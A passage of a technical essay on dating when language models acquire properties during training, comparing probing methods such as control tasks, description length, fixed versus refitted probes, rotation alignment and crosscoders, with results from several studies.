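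Control accuracy may change less in practice than in this example. Wang and colleagues reran control tasks at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, for 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic properties. The control scores changed very little, and for many properties the selectivity curve was almost the raw curve shifted vertically. They dated each property by the steepest rise in its curve, which a vertical shift doesn't affect, and checked whether this came before or after a peak in a measure based on the training loss. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the order in only 2 of 24 cases.

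For two of the properties, the length of a grammatical dependency and a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative at every checkpoint. Both depend heavily on context, so memorising a random label for each word was easier than predicting the real one. A fixed threshold that required positive selectivity would therefore never have dated either property.

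The control failed in another group of their tasks, where probes predicted statistics such as how strongly two neighbouring words are associated. No combination of words in the test data occurred in the fitting data, so the labels that the control probe had memorised didn't help it on the test data. Its R² was therefore negative, and selectivity exceeded the real probe's own score.

### Description length

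A probe needs fewer examples to learn a clear pattern than to memorise labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this difference into a score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she has to send for Bob to recover every label.

With the online code, she sends the labels in growing portions. For the first portion, with K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue. If the portions end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S,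 and p_i is the probe fitted to the first t_i examples, then

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | activations), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels of two kinds:

| Labels sent | Labels used to fit the probe | Bits per label, step 0 | Total | Bits per label, step 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
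| Next 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Next 800 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.15 | 120 |
| All 1,600 | | | 715 | | 410 |

By the last portion, the two probes are almost equally good, and their accuracies might be identical. The code for step 0 is still much longer because its probe needed more examples to perform that well.

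Voita and Titov first compared real tags with Hewitt and Liang's random ones, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the tags, and fitting removes units that take more bits to send than they save. The probe on ELMo's first layer started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. It kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

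They then compared the trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. These are the results for the first recurrent layer:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 |
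| Named entities | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |

For parts of speech, the two networks' accuracies look almost the same, while the code is 53% longer for the random network. This comparison slightly understates the difference in accuracy, because both accuracies are near 100%. The random network's error rate is nearly twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%), so error rates separate the networks at least as well as code length does. Accuracy also clearly separates them on phrase types.

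A stronger advantage of description length is that it is more stable. For parts of speech, the order in which accuracy ranked ELMo's first and second layers changed with the random seed, while the order by code length stayed the same. A score that varies less between fits would give a steadier estimate of onset, and description length could keep improving after accuracy has levelled off.

Measuring description length at every checkpoint is practical because the ten probes in Voita and Titov's schedule, trained on 0.1% to 50% of the data, together use about as many examples as one probe trained on the full dataset. If the dataset has only a few hundred examples, the first portions would have to be larger shares of it. The examples should also stay in the same order at every checkpoint, so that chance differences in the first portions don't change the estimate of when a property emerges.

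A short code doesn't show that training built the representation. With the word embeddings alone, the code for parts of speech was 462 kilobits long. ELMo's trained layers shortened it by 270 kilobits, but even its random layers shortened it by 168.

### What the activations add

Description length still gives the activations credit for anything that makes the labels easy to learn, including the identity of the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what the activations R add to a baseline B, such as the word embeddings:

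conditional score = score of a probe on B and R together − score of a probe on B alone

Subtracting B's score from R's can give a very different answer. Suppose a layer stores parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the embeddings, and subtraction would give a negative result. A probe given both inputs can use the embeddings for most words and the layer for the ambiguous ones.

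In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent difference between the layers was information that the embeddings already provided. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the embeddings fades, while information that depends on context persists much deeper.

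Hewitt and colleagues compared layers of finished networks, but the same explanation might apply to a probe curve that falls late in training. If the baseline is the checkpoint's own embeddings, which improve during training, the conditional score could fall even if the later layers still hold the same information. A baseline of word identities stays the same throughout training.

Conditional probing also doesn't settle which kind of probe to use. In the earlier example of two signs, suppose the word provides one sign and the activations the other. The conditional score for their product is then zero with a linear probe and high with a nonlinear one.

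### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard designed a control for properties that a probe could work out step by step. Their transformer trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, which tell a robot to move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. They divided the run of about 76,000 steps into three phases:

| Share of training | Programs the model wrote | Correct programs | Probe accuracy |
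|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Repetitive | About 10% | Erratic, sometimes high |
| 50 to 75% | Increasingly varied | 10% to 25% | Reached its lowest point |
| Last 25% | Varied | 25% to 92% | Rose steadily |

Accuracy dipped because the programs became more varied, not because the model forgot anything.

To test whether a probe has itself learned to interpret the commands, Jin and Rinard changed the commands' meanings rather than assigning a random label to each state. Random labels would destroy the structure of the programs, so even a probe that could interpret commands perfectly would fail.

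Besides swapping left and right turns, they tried a version that changed every command, so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot and "move" turned it left. These are the combined accuracies at the end of training, in percent:

| Probe | Original meanings | Turns swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

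Every probe did best with the original meanings, which suggests that the activations contain more than a list of commands. The gap between the original and altered meanings is a better guide to timing than accuracy alone. With the turns swapped, the gap stayed close to zero early on, even when scores were high, and became clearly positive only around the last quarter of training. With all commands changed, it was noisy in the first half and often negative.

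The larger drop in the last column may partly reflect a harder task. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands turn the robot, but when all commands have changed, four do. The robot's direction then changes far more often, so a probe has more to track. Swapping the turns avoids this problem, but it makes the new states so similar to the old ones that a probe could often convert one into the other, which would make the gap too small.

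In the second half of training, the gap for swapped turns rose with the share of correct programs (R² was 0.87 for the linear probe and just over 0.6 for the others). This is weak evidence of a connection, because that period had only about nine checkpoints and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate.

Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model had memorised states from its training data. That data showed the grid only after complete programs of at least six commands, so the model had never seen states after one to five commands. The strongest probe still predicted the robot's direction with 87% accuracy after five commands. However, the linear probe's accuracy for direction rose from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, which suggests that the model recalled some states.

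### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no existing baseline or limit on the probe can show that a representation contains linguistic structure. They used a probe on BERT to predict a nearby word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, given one word's activations. In the best layers, accuracy was 62% for the next word, 51% for the previous word, and 15% for words three places away. A probe for grammar might therefore use the activations only to identify the neighbouring words, and learn the grammar on its own. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and think that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

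Control tasks can't rule out that a probe infers tags from neighbouring words, because they test only whether the probe can memorise words. A higher score than on an untrained network doesn't rule this out either, since training may just have taught the network to store the neighbouring words more clearly. On this view, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Real tags follow patterns in the surrounding words and random tags don't, so a probe that used only the neighbours could also be selective.

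Restricting the probe didn't help in Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments. When probes were trained to name grammatical relations from up to 1,024 examples, they did better on BERT's context-free embeddings than on its sixth layer, which was the best layer with more data. This is the opposite of what Zhang and Bowman found when they compared trained and untrained networks. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that probes with little data rely on simple clues, such as the word "the", which are easiest to read from the embeddings.

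They also joined ELMo's word embeddings to an exact copy of themselves. This added no information and barely changed the final accuracy. But with up to about 2,000 training examples, probes on the doubled embeddings were more accurate than probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer, while probes on the original embeddings never were. This is a problem for description length, which is shorter when a probe learns from fewer examples. Activations have the same number of coordinates at every checkpoint, but their magnitude changes, which can similarly affect how fast a probe learns.

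Others question whether the distinction matters. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between learning a task and extracting linguistic structure. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and measure only how well that kind of probe can predict it. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept claims about how easy a task is to learn from the activations, but not conclusions about linguistic structure drawn from them. Jin and Rinard's control goes further because it tests one specific alternative explanation, but it requires a task whose rules the researcher can rewrite, which is hard to do with English grammar.

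Running the neighbouring-word probe at every checkpoint too would partly test the date obtained from the grammar probe. If both probes improve at the same time, the date may only mark when the network began to store its context more clearly. That explanation becomes less likely if the grammar probe keeps improving after the neighbouring-word probe has levelled off.

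## Fixed probes compared with fresh probes

Control tasks and description length both require fitting a new probe at each checkpoint, so the probe can adapt to changes in the activations. A fixed probe keeps the same weights, so it tests whether the network still represents the property in the same way. It doesn't relearn the task at each checkpoint, but its performance can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to when the representation formed.

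### A concept that turns

Suppose the activations encode a yes-or-no concept along one direction. The "yes" examples average +2 along this direction and the "no" examples average −2, both with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A linear probe that points in this direction is correct with probability Φ(2), or about 98%.

If training then rotates the direction by an angle θ and the two classes stay as far apart as before, a fresh probe learns the new direction and its accuracy stays at 98%. A fixed probe still measures along the old direction, where the class means are now 2 cos θ and −2 cos θ, so its accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ).

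| Angle θ | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Fixed probe | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% |

At 90 degrees, the fixed probe performs at chance, although the concept is as easy to decode as before. Past 90 degrees, it performs worse than chance because it swaps the two classes.

If the direction turns by 90 degrees at a steady rate over 10,000 steps, the possible designs give these curves:

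| Step | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe at each checkpoint | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Final probe applied backwards | 50% | 78% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| First probe applied forwards | 98% | 97% | 92% | 78% | 50% |
| One probe fitted on all checkpoints | 92% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| Final probe, after rotating the activations | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

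The concept was present at step 0, but the final probe's curve makes it look as if it formed during training, with an onset near step 4,400 for a threshold of 90%. The curve shows when the network's coordinates aligned with their final position. A concept that did form during training could produce the same curve if its direction stayed fixed and the distance between the classes grew from zero at the right rate. The fresh probe distinguishes the two cases, because its curve would also start at 50% if the concept had formed during training.

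The probe fitted on all checkpoints has a direction halfway between the first and last directions, so it scores highest in the middle of training. If the direction had turned by 180 degrees, this probe would have scored 50% at the start and end of training and 98% in the middle, as if the concept had formed and then disappeared.

### What a rise or a fall means

| Design | A rise in accuracy | A fall in accuracy |
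|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe at each checkpoint | This type of probe can extract the property more easily | It can extract the property less easily |
| Final probe applied backwards | The signal along the final direction became stronger | That signal became weaker for a time |
| Early probe applied forwards | The signal along the early direction became stronger | It became weaker, or moved elsewhere |
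| One probe fitted on all checkpoints | The signal along a compromise direction became stronger | It became weaker, or moved away from the compromise |
| Fixed probe after rotation | The signal became stronger where the rotation predicts it | It became weaker, or changed in a way that no rotation describes |

A fixed probe can also fail when the concept's direction hasn't turned. If training adds 2 to every activation along that direction, the "no" examples move from −2 to 0, which is the probe's threshold, and accuracy drops to 75%. The probe still ranks the examples as well as before, so its AUROC doesn't change. A network might also store the concept in two places. If training erases the copy that the fixed probe uses, the fixed probe falls to chance, while a fresh probe can still use the other copy.

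High scores from a fixed probe are therefore easier to interpret than low ones. If a probe trained on the final checkpoint already works at step 1,000, the direction it uses was in place by then, and the probe found it without training on labelled activations from that step. The probe may still depend on something simple, such as which word is present, if the network keeps that information in the same place throughout training.

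With enough compute, one can fit a probe at every checkpoint and test it at every other checkpoint. If the concept's direction only rotates during training, each probe works at its own checkpoint and nearby ones. If the concept forms at some step and its direction then stays fixed, no probe works on checkpoints before that step, and every probe fitted after that step works on all checkpoints after it.

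### Probes for a binding task

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by Ravulapalli and Chadha, gives the clearest comparison of the two designs over a series of checkpoints. Its task tests whether a language model can keep track of pairs, each consisting of an entity and a one-word "obligation". Each prompt lists several pairs, followed by distracting text and a question asking for one entity's obligation. The pairs are drawn afresh for every prompt, so the entity alone doesn't reveal the answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token of the question, and has to pick the right obligation out of 25. Chance is 4%, but the relevant baseline is 17%, which a probe that only identified the obligations in a list of six could get by guessing among them.

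Ravulapalli and Chadha compared fixed and fresh probes while training a language model to write code with reinforcement learning. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A fresh probe's score fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the fixed probe had lost, or about half.

The numbers don't show that rotation accounts for the recovered half and lost information for the rest. The fixed probe may have relied on one of several copies of the pairing, or the activations may have shifted relative to its thresholds. The fresh probe's loss of 0.072 could mean that the information is still there but harder for a linear probe to extract. Ravulapalli and Chadha also say that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from information loss.

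The paper also reports that a held-out probe showed no trend over 2,400 steps of this kind of training, which seems to contradict the fall in the fresh probe's accuracy. The two results probably come from different series of checkpoints. The "no trend" result comes from five checkpoints. The fixed probe's steady decline has an exact p-value of 0.0004, or 2/5,040, which is the probability that seven values in random order would form a perfect rise or fall. Five values can't give a p-value below 2/120, or 0.017, so the fixed and fresh curves must have more than five points and most likely have seven.

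With only five checkpoints, a rank correlation between score and training step also can't reach significance at the 5% level unless the scores are in perfect order. A decline from 0.864 to 0.792 with one small reversal would count as no trend. So the two results are compatible, and the longer series is better evidence about whether the fresh probe's accuracy fell.

### Rotating one checkpoint onto another

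If training mostly rotates the activations, one can estimate the rotation and undo it before applying the fixed probe. The usual method is called orthogonal Procrustes:

1. Run the same inputs through both checkpoints and collect the activations in two matrices, A for the checkpoint where the probe was fitted and B for the other, with one row per token. Subtract the mean from each column.
2. Find the rotation R for which BR is as close as possible to A, in total squared distance. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, the answer is R = UVᵀ. (This can include a reflection.)
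3. Apply the fixed probe to the rotated activations of new inputs.

None of these steps uses labels. A fixed probe with weights w gives a rotated activation xR the score xRw, which is the score a linear probe with weights Rw would give the original activation x. High accuracy therefore means that the property is linearly decodable at the other checkpoint, along the direction predicted by the general movement of the activations.

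*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70m between steps 3,000 and 143,000, but with a sparse autoencoder instead of a labelled probe. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Its score is the share of variance in the activations that it reconstructs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is worse than predicting the mean scores below 0. In the third layer, the autoencoder scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other checkpoint and 0.73 after rotation.

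A rotation therefore accounts for most of the failure. The remaining gap of about 0.18 could come from directions that stretched or shrank, or from features that formed between the two steps. In a small two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, the change between two late checkpoints was much milder. The autoencoder scored 0.90 to 0.95 without rotation and at least 0.98 with it.

McCann reports that the Pythia rotation R is a distance ‖R − I‖ of 16.81 from no rotation. In 512 dimensions, the square of this distance is 1,024 minus twice the trace of R, so the trace is about 371. Dividing by 512 gives the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version, 0.72, which corresponds to 44 degrees. A turn of that size would leave the fixed probe in the example above at 93%. Reconstructing all the activations is a much stricter test than telling two classes apart, so the autoencoder's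 collapse doesn't mean a labelled probe would have collapsed.

Networks trained from different random seeds are much further apart. The distance between Pythia-70m models with different seeds was 32.0, which gives an average cosine of almost exactly zero. A probe from one training run is therefore useless for working out when anything developed in another run unless someone aligns the two networks first.

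The alignment can go wrong. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so one estimated from too few tokens will fit noise. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map fitted by least squares causes a different problem. Applying the fixed probe after this map is mathematically the same as fitting a fresh regression whose targets are the fixed probe's scores at the original checkpoint. If those scores are accurate, they are nearly as good as labels, so the "fixed" probe has become a fresh one. It could then succeed on an untrained network for the same reasons as any fresh probe.

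### Stale probes after fine-tuning

Some companies use fixed probes to monitor deployed models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two language models to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and applied the same probes again, at six layers and with five versions of each probe.

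After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 43% did. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a loss of that size, compared with 8% of those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones.

In most cases the information was still in the activations. In 42 cases Duan examined, a retrained probe recovered a median of 98% of the loss, compared with half on the binding task. Duan also aligned the updated activations with the original ones, using pairs from the same unlabelled prompts. This repaired all 111 stale probes tested.

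The standard for repair was lenient: a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Recoveries were usually much better than this minimum. Aligned probes for personal information reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. Random rotations and deliberately mismatched pairs of activations made the scores much worse, so the alignment relied on a real correspondence between the two models.

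These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can move a representation without erasing it. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where a network may be forming the representation for the first time. If a probe trained on the final checkpoint fails at step 1,000, the network may have represented the concept elsewhere at that step, or it may not have represented it yet. When LoRA updates to a finished model make a probe fail, it is mostly because the representation has moved.

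### Text positions and answer positions

Whether a fixed probe keeps working can depend on which token it uses. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained language models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Linear probes classified German texts as written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock fitted a probe on one version of a model and tested it on the other, in both directions, so half of the tests applied a probe from the final model to the earlier one. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately so that a simple shift or change of scale could not break the probe.

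The results are in units of d′, the distance between the two classes divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the turning example, d′ is 4, and a turn of 60 degrees reduces it to 2 for the fixed probe. When the probes used activations averaged over the text itself, transfer to the other version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, transfer lowered d′ by between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network.

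The good transfer at the text positions is partly a ceiling effect. For the textbook summaries, 89% of the scores were already as high as the method could measure, so it could have missed a small loss. The short chat messages are a better test because the probes had room to get worse. The largest loss for any model on the chats was 0.16. But a classifier that used only word frequencies also did well on them, with a d′ of 1.73, so the probes may have transferred well because both versions of a model represent the words similarly.

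At the last token, fresh probes also did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. Laubrock concludes that post-training reorganised this position and, in some models, degraded the information there. Someone using a fixed probe to date a representation could therefore conclude that it was stable or that it had recently changed, depending on which token they probed.

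### Forward transfer of large probes

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that keep working as a model trains, so that developers could monitor it without running slow benchmarks. Their probes predict whether the model will answer a given question correctly. The "submodel" probe is a small transformer that takes the hidden states of every layer as input, and the LoRA probe adds trainable weights to the network. They fitted both at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B and applied them to later checkpoints.

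The submodel probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.764 to 0.751 at the last checkpoint, while the LoRA probe's fell from 0.674 to 0.568. Liu and colleagues take the submodel result to mean that the relation between hidden states and success is a property of the architecture rather than of the particular weights.

This goes further than the evidence, because some questions are hard at every stage of training. A probe that only estimated question difficulty could transfer well without detecting anything about what the model had learned. One of their own tests suggests this. Adding noise to a checkpoint's weights lowered its success rate from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe missed most of that decline, and its average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. It could still rank the questions, with its AUROC falling slightly from 0.79 to 0.76. Each checkpoint also has its own success rate on each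 question, so the probe's target changes and the transfer scores don't track a single fixed property.

In the transfer tables, an older probe outscored a fresh one on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with only 100 available for fitting. The submodel probe from step 800,000 scored 0.821 at step 1,000,000, while the fresh probe fitted at that step scored 0.797. With enough data and a good fit, a fresh probe shouldn't do worse than an older one of the same type. When it does, either the fresh curve partly reflects fitting errors or the test set is too small to rank the two.

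### Angles between fresh probes

Researchers can also measure how far probes rotate between checkpoints, without using accuracy. To compare two probes with several output classes, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues build matrices Q₁ and Q₂, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as each probe's weights. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If each probe has a single direction, the only angle is the ordinary one between two lines.

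In BERT, this turning slowed from about 45 degrees per saved checkpoint to between 5 and 20. The slowdown per training step was even greater, because late checkpoints were much further apart than early ones. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used 29 checkpoints from the first 20,000 steps and another 29 covering all 2 million.

They also found that probes from training runs with different random starting weights were more than 80 degrees apart, while probes from runs with the same starting weights but slightly different data were about 60 degrees apart. But the probes got most of their information from similar layers across seeds, so different networks can represent a property at the same depth in unrelated directions.

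An angle between two fresh probes includes errors in fitting as well as movement in the network. Take the turning example, add noise coordinates to make 512 in total, and fit simple linear probes that weight each coordinate by its average product with the label. With 160 examples, the cosine between a fitted probe and the true direction is about

2 / √(4 + 512/160) = 0.745

so the probe is off by 42 degrees. Two such probes, fitted on separate samples from the same checkpoint, would be about 56 degrees apart, although the network hasn't changed at all. With 4,700 examples the angle would be about 13 degrees. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the data at one checkpoint shows how much of an angle is due to noise. In the BERT study, the small angles late in training suggest that noise was not a large part of the result by then.

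The angles between probes from different checkpoints can show when a representation settles into its final direction, even when probe accuracy doesn't. But they can't show when the representation formed, because a probe fitted to an untrained network also has a direction, and a representation can keep rotating long after the network has learned it.

### Dictionaries shared across checkpoints

A probe fitted on all checkpoints has to use one direction for all of them. A crosscoder avoids this restriction. It is a sparse autoencoder with a single list of features for several checkpoints, but with separate weights for each checkpoint. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow features through the training of three language models. For an input whose activation at checkpoint c is x_c, the feature strengths are

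f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(c) x_c + b), summed over the checkpoints

and the reconstruction at each checkpoint is W_dec(c) f plus a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Each feature has its own direction at each checkpoint, so a concept that only turns can remain a single feature.

To find out whether a feature belongs to one checkpoint or both, one can compare the lengths of its two directions:

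relative strength = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature matters mainly for reconstructing the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it matters mainly for the second, and a value near 0.5 means it matters equally for both. The concept in the turning example would stay at 0.5, so the crosscoder would correctly show no new concept forming. This assumes the activations are similar in size at both checkpoints, because larger activations need longer directions.

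Bayazit and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributes to a task, by estimating how the model's preference for the correct verb form would change if the feature were set to zero. They divided each feature's effect among the checkpoints. These are some of the features they found in Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
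|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The feature for plural people seems to have become useful between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and three checkpoints can't date it more precisely. The numbers are shares rather than amounts, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.30 shows that the feature had less effect at the last checkpoint than at the middle one, but not how large either effect was. Because researchers don't choose the crosscoder's features, the property they want to date may be spread over several features or missing altogether.

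A shared dictionary can also overstate what an early checkpoint represents. A feature's strength depends on the activations from all the checkpoints together, so the crosscoder can detect a concept in the final network and use it to help reconstruct the early network's activations. This works whenever the early activations vary with the concept, as even an untrained network's activations often do. Including a step 0 checkpoint would show how strong a feature looks before any training.

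## When a probe succeeds before the model's own output

Researchers can also compare a probe's curve with a curve for the model's own answers at the same checkpoints. The probe often succeeds first, and two explanations fit the same pair of curves. The network may have learned the task before it learned to express the answer. Or it may have stored only information from which the answer could be computed, and the probe learned the missing step from the correct labels it was trained on.

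### Hidden states and the readout

The readout gives each token v a score, or logit, of h · w_v, where h is the last hidden state and w_v is the token's row in the readout. Training changes both, so between two checkpoints the logit changes by

Δ(h · w_v) = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. He and colleagues point out that logits alone can't separate these terms, although many studies use logits to determine when a model acquires an ability.

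When the model chooses between "are" and "is", only the difference between two logits matters:

margin = h · (w_are − w_is)

The model answers "are" when the margin, (w_are − w_is) · h, is positive. A probe can use any direction in h that separates plural from singular subjects, but the model can use only w_are − w_is. Suppose the first coordinate of h is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always 1. If w_are − w_is = (0, −1), the margin is always −1, so the model always answers "is" and is right half the time, while a probe on the first coordinate is always right. Training can fix this by changing the readout difference to (1, 0), or by keeping the readout and making the second coordinate −1 for plural subjects and +1 for singular ones.

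He and colleagues compared probes with the model's own choices, counting a choice as correct if the right token had a higher logit than one wrong alternative:

| Model and example | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
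| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "Katherine can't help" (herself or himself) | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In the first three rows, the probe was near its ceiling at step 512 while the output was at or below chance. Random features are an unlikely explanation given the step-0 scores, so by step 512 the network must have learned something about which nouns are plural and kept it available at the end of the prompt.

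The model may not have learned agreement, though. The subject is the first noun in all of these sentences, so a probe could learn from the labels to read the first noun's number, whereas the model has to work out which noun the verb agrees with. Sentences with another noun before the subject, such as "Near the cabinets, the key", would test whether the probe is only reading the first noun.

Pythia-1B's score of 0.22 is worse than chance, but it shows that the model's logits contained information about the subject's number. Half of the subjects are singular, so a model that ignored number would score 0.50. Reversing every choice Pythia-1B made would give 0.78.

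With "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improved together, and by step 2,000 the output was slightly ahead (on a somewhat larger set of sentences). On the first two tasks, the probe's lead was short. The output had already improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the delay could be a few steps or several hundred, out of 143,000 training steps.

Some gaps between probe and output accuracy never closed. At the end of training, the probe could tell which of two numbers was greater with an accuracy of 1.00, while the output scored 0.63, a gap of 0.37. But the gap was already about 0.36 in the untrained network, where the probe scored 0.86 and the output should be at chance (0.50). The final gap is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned more than its output showed.

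### Swapping readouts

To test whether the readout was limiting the model's performance, He and colleagues decoded one checkpoint's hidden states with the readouts of other checkpoints. If only the readout lagged, a later readout should produce the right answers from the same hidden states.

On the simplest agreement task in Pythia-6.9B, even the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint was at chance when applied to the hidden states from step 512. A slow readout therefore can't by itself explain why the probe succeeded before the model's own output. The hidden states also had to change before any of these readouts could use the information about grammatical number.

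Swapping readouts between checkpoints helped more with ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout reduced the loss on Pythia-1B's step-512 hidden states by 0.15 nats per token, and on its step-256 states by 1.50. Most of this reduction came from the other eight languages, because English made up only 2.3% of the predictions. The best readout reduced the English loss by about 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The agreement tasks are in English, so the large average reduction is weak evidence about them.

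In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, replacing the model's own readout with the final readout improved agreement from 0.800 to 0.925 on the same hidden states. But when He and colleagues first used the Procrustes method to rotate the final readout onto the step-1,000 readout, its accuracy fell to 0.566.

This doesn't prove that the original gain was an artefact. The rotation is fitted to about 50,000 rows at once, and the difference between "are" and "is" hardly affects the fit, so the rotation may have turned that difference away from the number signal. Still, the readout seems to have been holding the model back under one choice of coordinates, while under the other the final readout seems worse than the model's own. I wouldn't use a result this sensitive to the choice of coordinates to date anything.

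### A faster readout

He and colleagues also changed the readout during training. They trained small models with 31 million parameters on the same data, in the same order and from the same initial weights. Three of these models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual value.

The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and He and colleagues compared its predictions with the class of the model's top-ranked token. At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. The lead disappeared by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs, and by step 2,048 in the slow run.

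Swapping readouts between checkpoints supported the same conclusion. In the slow run, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after rotation. In the fast run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. All the runs' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the learning rate mostly affected when the models learned to express this information.

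This is the best evidence for the optimistic reading, because He and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the gap changed with it. But they ran each learning rate only once, and a faster readout also changes the hidden states, since the training signal reaches them through the readout. Token frequency is much simpler than agreement. The readout held about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% of Pythia-1B's, so its speed may matter less in larger models.

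### Eight algorithmic tasks

In a study of small transformers, Billa found that probes succeeded before the model's own output on all eight tasks. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and remainders. Billa trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, and probed all but the largest, training a fresh linear probe at each checkpoint to predict the answer tokens.

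These are some of the scores at the last checkpoint before a model's accuracy reached 0.5 and stayed there:

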